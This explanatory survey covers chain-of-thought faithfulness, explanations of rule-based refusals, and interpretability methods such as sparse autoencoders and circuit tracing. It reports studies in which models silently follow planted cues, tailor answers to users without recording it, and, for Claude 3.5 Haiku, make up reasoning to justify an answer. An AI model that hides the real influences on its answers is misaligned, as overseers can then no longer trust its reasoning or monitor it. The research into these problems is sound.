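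Anthropic had said in its system cards, the documents it publishes about each model, that its recent models use such cues too rarely for the test to work. The 2026 post *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work* disputes this. Its author designed a rerun of the test on 30 models, and automated research software from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried it out. Every model still followed some wrong cues, and the recent Fable 5 did so most often among the Claude models.

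When a cue changed the answer, all 30 models were more likely to say they had relied on it if it pointed to a wrong answer than if it pointed to the right one. The median gap was 34 percentage points. Part of that gap came from the test, because a model that fails a question once may solve it properly on the second attempt and be counted as unfaithful even though it has no cue to report. Dropping the questions that a model sometimes solved unaided cut the gap to 19 points. Anthropic's study did not deal with this problem, so its rates may be somewhat too low.

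OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed wrong cues comparatively often and rarely mentioned them. However, OpenAI and Google release only summaries of their models' reasoning, as Anthropic does for its newest models, so a summary may have left out a cue that the full text mentioned. The rerun also failed to reproduce Anthropic's figures for DeepSeek-R1. R1's reasoning seemed much more faithful than Anthropic had reported when Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge, but the older Claude 3 Opus gave a rate close to the published one for the same transcripts. The choice of judge affects the rates so much that comparing them across studies is risky.

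In practice, information often reaches a model through a tool that fetches emails or files. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models evidence of a user's preferences, such as their politics, before a question about a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees. They counted how often an answer followed the preference although the reasoning recorded no decision to tailor it:

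$$\text{unreported adoption} = \text{share of answers that follow the cue} \times (1 - \text{share of those that record the decision}).$$

If half the answers follow the preference and 40 per cent of those do not record the decision, the rate is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. For every model, the rate was between 3 and 21 percentage points higher when the text arrived through a tool than when the same text was in the user's message. Instructing the models to name the source of every relevant fact narrowed the difference for seven of them, but for four of those seven this was mainly because they got worse at reporting cues in the user's message. A bank's model would probably read an applicant's file through a tool, where these models reported cues least.

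### Whether an omission makes reasoning unfaithful

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that the cue test confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning, because no short text can list everything that affected an answer. The cue test classed at least 80 per cent of the relevant chains from three small models as unfaithful. Replacing each of those chains with three dots changed more than a fifth of the answers in many settings, so the text had affected those answers even though it omitted the cue.

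They also found that a cue can influence the answer through the reasoning without being mentioned there. If the professor favours (B), the model may write only arguments for (B), and those arguments then contribute to its answer. But a reader cannot tell from the text that the professor's opinion is why the model wrote only those arguments.

They also argue that a model often mentions the cue if it tries again. With 16 attempts, one model had a nearly 90 per cent chance of mentioning the professor at least once, but the other two stayed below half, and extra attempts barely raised the chance for cues hidden in metadata or marks. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a 13 per cent chance on each attempt gives an 89 per cent chance over 16, and a user normally sees only one attempt.

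METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, made a more practical defence in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), which treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad. A model can use some cues immediately, without writing them down, but if it cannot do a task without written working, that working has to appear somewhere in the text.

To test this, METR gave three models mathematics problems that they could not otherwise solve, along with clues to the answers. Some clues had to be decoded, such as a note in a software log that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. In 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not decode without writing out their reasoning, METR found only three in which the reasoning plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue.

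This standard is looser than Anthropic's. Given the clue "7 + 8 × 2", a model could multiply 8 by 2, add 7 and say the idea came from a dream, and its reasoning would pass. The stated source is false, but anyone monitoring the model would notice something odd. METR also had a second model read the problem, the reasoning and the answer, without the clue. The second model detected 99.3 per cent of the runs that used a clue and correctly identified 96.2 per cent of the runs that had no clue. It did about as well on easy clues that the reasoning often failed to mention.

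METR's result is strong evidence about tasks that need written working, although the team used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which may also have made them mention the clues more. Many influences on an answer need no written working. When Gema and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna look for answers tailored to a user's preference, it scored only 0.71 to 0.73, where guessing would score 0.5. Access to the reasoning added at most 0.02. A preference for certain postcodes is more like this tailoring than like a coded clue, because a model can favour a postcode without writing anything about it.

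### True reasons and bad advice

When a fixed set of rules makes a decision and a language model only explains it, anyone with the rules can check the explanation exactly. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) checked explanations this way for seven rule systems, three covering US benefits (food assistance, public housing and student aid) and four controlling access to software.

In one case, a family applied for public housing with assets above the $100,000 limit and a suitable home of its own. Either fact bars admission. Google's Gemma-4-12B correctly explained that the assets exceeded the limit and cited the right regulation, but did not mention the home. If the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, the agency will still refuse it because of the home.

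Arunkumar asks whether an explanation offers recourse: could changing the facts it cites reverse the decision, without changing what the person asked for? He defines a reason as a smallest set of facts that guarantees the refusal. If $\Delta$ is the set of cited facts that can change, the explanation passes when

$$\Delta \cap R \neq \emptyset \quad \text{for every reason } R.$$

The family was refused for two reasons, {assets} and {home}. An explanation that cites only the assets fails because it misses the second reason. A single reason is enough only if it shares a fact with every other reason. In six of the seven systems, 95 to 100 per cent of the refusals with several reasons had no single correct reason that was enough.

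Arunkumar tested 20 models on 210 refusals chosen for having several reasons. For eight of the models, the table shows the percentage of explanations that cited a rule that had applied and the percentage that offered recourse.

| Model | Cited a rule that applied | Offered recourse | Offered recourse when asked for every rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 88 | 23 | 84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75 | 31 | 55 |
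| Qwen3-14B | 92 | 40 | 79 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 82 | 70 | 84 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 80 | 97 | 98 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 84 | 92 | 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97 | 94 | 96 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 85 | 99 | 99 |

The first two columns are almost unrelated. Qwen3-14B cited a true reason more often than GPT-6.1 Sol but offered recourse less than half as often, mostly because it stopped before covering every reason. Models failed more often when there were more reasons. The 11 smallest models averaged 59 per cent with two reasons and 12 per cent with four or more, while the five commercial models fell from 99 to 84 per cent. An adverse action notice limited to four reasons, as the commentary on Regulation B advises, could fail in the same way.

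Language models that grade explanations can also miss the problem. When three models were asked whether the stated reasons were correct, they gave high marks to 84 to 89 per cent of the explanations and barely distinguished the useful ones from the rest. When Arunkumar asked whether acting on the explanation would work, GPT-6 Luna distinguished them almost perfectly, but Qwen3.8-27B did much worse.

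Passing the test does not guarantee good advice, because the test requires only that some change to the cited facts would work. A notice citing the invented loan applicant's late payments and debt would pass, but an applicant who only matched the reference applicant on both would be refused again. Arunkumar therefore asked three of the smaller models what the person should change, and applied exactly those changes. Only 17 to 21 per cent of the explanations led to approval. When the same models were given a computed list of every reason, an average of 95 per cent of their explanations offered recourse. An agency that has its rules in software could routinely supply such a list.

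Some people can do nothing to reverse a refusal. In the three benefit systems, this was true of between 45 and 86 per cent of the refusals with several reasons when facts such as citizenship were held fixed. Arunkumar did not measure whether the models tell applicants this. The percentages count every combination of facts equally, so they do not estimate how many real applicants are in this position. Arunkumar also relied on a language model to identify the facts that each explanation cited, though a human check of 200 explanations gave the same verdict on 95 per cent of them.

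### Evidence from inside the model

Arunkumar could compute the true reasons because somebody had written down the rules, but no written rules exist for an answer that a language model reaches by itself. A cue test supplies only one known influence, so a chain of thought that mentions the cue may still misreport everything else. Researchers have also built tasks whose output shows which intermediate steps the model must have computed, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that such checks are still task-specific.

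Measurements of a model's internal activity can reveal influences that its written reasoning omits. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin with probes, which are small classifiers trained on that activity. Probes applied before the model wrote any reasoning predicted whether it would use a planted hint, and they did so as well as a language model that read the whole chain of reasoning afterwards. Probes applied after the reasoning did better than that language model. A probe can show that information about the hint is present, but not how the model uses it to produce an answer.

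Anthropic traced some of those steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), the company found cases in which the model had started from an answer in the prompt and made up a plausible chain of reasoning to support it. This was visible in a diagram of the model's internal computation but not in the reasoning it wrote out.

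## Simpler models that imitate a language model's internals

Anthropic's diagram of Claude 3.5 Haiku came from circuit tracing, which imitates a model's internal parts with simpler ones. Scoring the words of a prompt shows which ones mattered, but not what the model did with them. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and "Dallas" and "capital" would probably score highest. The model may have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it may have memorised a sentence that mentions both cities. The scores could be the same either way, although a model that works out the state first is more likely to get other cities right.

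Many researchers have turned to studying the internal parts of models. Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed 617 papers from 2023 and 2024 and found that 31 per cent dealt with explanations in terms of concepts, including those from sparse autoencoders, and 18 per cent with feature attribution.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Most language models are transformers, which have two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons) process the information at each position. Between layers, the model's state at each position is a long list of numbers. The individual numbers are hard to interpret. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found them no easier to interpret than random combinations of the numbers. A common explanation is that a model represents more concepts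 than there are numbers in the list, so each number helps represent many concepts.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts the list into a much longer one, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then reconstructs the original list from it. It is trained to reconstruct the list accurately while using few non-zero entries. The longer list might have 64 times as many entries, with only 32 of them non-zero at once. Researchers call each entry in the longer list a feature or a latent, and "latent" avoids confusion with a model's inputs, which are also called features. To label a latent, they look at the texts in which it is most active, or have a language model do so. For example, they would label a latent "Texas" if those texts all concern Texas.

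A sparse autoencoder describes the model's state at one point, but not how the model computes the next state. A transcoder is a surrogate model for one part of that computation, an MLP layer. It takes the layer's input and predicts the layer's output, using the same kind of long list of mostly zeros in between.

### Building a replacement model

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, combine these parts as follows:

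1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads the model's state at one layer and can add to the output of that MLP layer and all later ones. The imitated output of layer $\ell$ is $\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'}$, where $a^{\ell'}$ lists the activity of the latents at layer $\ell'$ and $W^{\ell' \to \ell}$ contains their weights. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million latents, of which about 235 are active at an average token.
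2. Put the transcoder in place of the MLP layers. The result is the replacement model.
3. Freeze what the transcoder does not cover. For the prompt in question, record how much each position drew on every other position in the original model, and treat those amounts as constants.
4. Add error terms, which are the differences between the original MLP outputs and the imitated ones.
5. Compute the contribution of each latent $s$ to each later latent $t$, which is $a_s w_{s \to t}$, its activity times a weight. The contributions to a latent, including those from error terms and from the words of the prompt, add up to its total input. The latent becomes active if that total passes a threshold.
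6. Draw the contributions as a network of nodes and arrows, called an attribution graph, and remove the weak ones. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained. Researchers then group similar latents by hand.

Freezing makes the fifth step simple because it removes interactions. In the loan model, holding late payments at 2 would give the debt ratio a fixed slope, but it would hide that the late payments made the slope so steep. Attribution graphs similarly leave out why the model attended to one word rather than another.

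### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the Dallas prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In their graph, latents for "Dallas" activate latents for "Texas", while latents for "capital" activate a group that promotes naming a capital. The "Texas" latents and this group then feed another group that promotes the word "Austin". The graph also has a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use the two-step route and a shortcut at the same time.

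The graph describes the replacement model, so the team tested the graph by changing the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" latents weakened the "Texas" ones but left the capital-naming group largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the capital-naming group made the model produce words that were not capitals.

Then the team replaced the "Texas" latents with "California" latents found with a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the two-step route, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce the capital of California. Some replacements that were not American states also worked, but the team had to activate them more strongly.

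The method can also reveal steps that would be hard to guess from the answer. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one group of latents that works out the last digit from the 6 and the 9, and another that estimates the total. Together they give 95. When the team suppressed the latents for the final 6, the model answered 98, so only the last digit was wrong.

### How closely the imitation matches

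The replacement model can also run without frozen attention or error terms. When run this way, the largest replacement for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original in 50 per cent of cases. Ameisen and colleagues counted only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, so the rate on ordinary text is probably higher.

With the error terms, the outputs match exactly, but only because those terms correct whatever the transcoder gets wrong. In one graph that the team presents as representative, 61 per cent of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt and the rest to error terms. Even if the outputs matched perfectly without the error terms, that would not show that the two models compute the answer in the same way. The two lenders also got identical scores, though one used a formula and the other a table.

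Changing the original model is therefore a more important check. The graphs' estimates of how strongly one latent influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first latent from the original model. The team also made the same changes in the original and in the frozen copy the graphs are based on. One layer later, the effects in the two models were similar in direction (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction). The differences grew over more layers, and the copy's effect sizes were sometimes badly wrong.

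The tests on individual examples are coarser. Lindsey and colleagues usually changed whole groups of latents at once and used the layer where the effect was largest, which biases the results in the graph's favour. But they chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust either to fit what they found.

Lindsey and colleagues judged that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes. That success rate would be too low for a lender, which must give reasons to every applicant it refuses.

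Some of the failures follow from the design. The model correctly answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traced this answer to option (B) in the question but did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year, because that step depended on the frozen attention. In another case, a request for malware used scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused it. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the team could not trace the refusal back to those words.

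Labels for latents can also be wrong. In arithmetic, Ameisen and colleagues could check latents against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and they found that they had mislabelled some when they had only examples of text to go by. They had thought one latent represented any sum ending in 5, but it responded only to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect worse mistakes with less tidy subjects, such as the many kinds of request that a model refuses.

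### Convincing labels for random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) evaluated sparse autoencoders with the randomisation test that others had used on heat maps. They took Pythia open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced their weights with random numbers, and trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations.

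A version of Llama 3.1 wrote an explanation for each of 100 latents from every autoencoder. The model was then given texts with certain words marked and had to use the explanation to decide which markings were correct. This is a standard way to measure whether a latent is interpretable.

The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest Pythia model, but the random versions scored lower in the smallest. As a control, the team gave each word new random numbers every time it appeared, which produced scores close to chance.

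A possible explanation is that a random network still starts from the same numbers whenever a word appears, so an autoencoder can find a latent that is active only for "dog", for example. Such a latent is easy to label accurately. Latents from later layers tended to respond to a wider range of words in the trained models, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, but to only one word or a few in the random models. The score does not reflect this difference, and Heap and colleagues do not claim that sparse autoencoders learn nothing from a trained model.

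Their result means that a high label score is weak evidence that a latent reflects something the model learned. The result is less of a problem for the Dallas graph, because a random network could not have been steered from Austin to Sacramento. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out the more general problem that nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare the latents with.

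### Comparisons with simpler methods

Researchers can avoid that problem by testing whether sparse autoencoders help with a task that has a measurable result. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested detecting a concept in a text and steering a model to write about it. They used two layers in each of two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, and 500 concepts per task, taken from the labels of a public collection of sparse autoencoders.

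To evaluate steering, another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a 0 on any of them made the overall score 0. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning (training the model further on examples).

One of the best methods for detecting a concept was among the simplest. It subtracts the model's average activity on texts without the concept from its average on texts with it, then measures how far a new text's activity points in the direction of that difference. It needed only 144 example texts per concept, which cost less than a cent to generate. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive on either task.

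Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect users with harmful intent, including those who disguise their requests to get past a model's safeguards. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others with new disguises. The test also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

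A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the model's raw activity, was nearly perfect even on the new prompts. A detector that used one latent could not fit the training prompts. One that used about 20 latents fit them but did distinctly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half of this gap. Linear probes also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction than on the raw activity, which suggests that the reconstruction lacks relevant information.

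The team decided to make research on improving sparse autoencoders a lower priority but to keep using them as one tool among several. It also doubted that related methods, including transcoders, would transform the field soon. Other results contributed to that decision. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports no way of adding sparse autoencoders to simple detectors that consistently improved results. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the same researchers recall that promising early results repeatedly disappeared once they found a stronger method to compare with.

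### Replies and newer work

The harmful-intent test partly depends on the assumption that a detector using only a few concepts will work better on new prompts. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept. In that case, the probe may do well by combining many concepts, and the autoencoder may be describing the model correctly.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that *AxBench* tested sparse autoencoders unfairly. When they used supervised training to choose and label the latents, steering worked nearly as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters. This suggests that poor selection and labelling caused much of the original failure. But supervised training requires labelled examples, and not needing them was one of the attractions of sparse autoencoders. Prompting had also beaten fine-tuning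 in the original comparison.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that sparse autoencoders are most useful for finding concepts nobody has thought of, and concede that the method may be less effective when people already know which concept they want. The negative results above fit this distinction because the researchers in those studies had named every concept in advance.

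Smith and colleagues also had one success of the kind Peng's team has in mind. They used their autoencoders to discover that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and then corrected the data. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that simpler methods could detect such accidental clues about as well. Autoencoders are more promising for discovery than for detection, but their use for discovery also needs to be compared with simple methods.

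Circuit tracing has become easier to repeat since May 2025, when Anthropic released its software for open-weight models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*). Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind, have replicated and extended the work, according to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs. *ADAG* (2026) cites a very similar two-step route from city to state to capital in Llama 3.1 8B, so the Dallas result is not unique to Claude.

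Other work tries to automate the labelling that people otherwise do by hand. *ADAG* groups and describes the parts of a graph automatically, and its developers ran it on a whole set of questions about capitals. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) has a language model write four or five variants of a prompt that change the names but keep the structure. A latent that represents Texas should respond to a variant about Houston but not to one about Oakland.

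### Scientific understanding as an aim

Moshkovitz and colleagues criticize methods that claim to help the people who use explanations, but exempt research on model internals aimed mainly at scientific understanding. Lindsey and colleagues similarly compare their method to a microscope, whose value depends on the discoveries it makes possible. By that standard, a method that performs worse than a linear probe may still be valuable, because a probe can detect harmful intent without showing how the model arrives at an answer.

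*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) uses attribution graphs as evidence on whether language models understand anything. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has to choose one further symptom to ask about in a pregnant patient with severe abdominal pain. The graph indicates that the model inferred a diagnosis from the symptoms and used it to choose its question, which was about visual disturbances. When the original researchers suppressed that diagnosis inside the model, it asked instead about loss of appetite, a sign of its second-choice diagnosis.

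The exemption covers tests of usefulness, but a scientific claim still has to be true. A latent that would have looked just as meaningful in a random network is poor evidence about what a model has learned, whoever the explanation is for. The exemption also no longer applies once somebody uses the method to make a decision, such as whether a model is safe to release. Lindsey and colleagues hope that circuit tracing will eventually help with safety audits, but they warn that if an audit with the current version found no problem, that would be only modest evidence of safety, because the method could easily have missed one.
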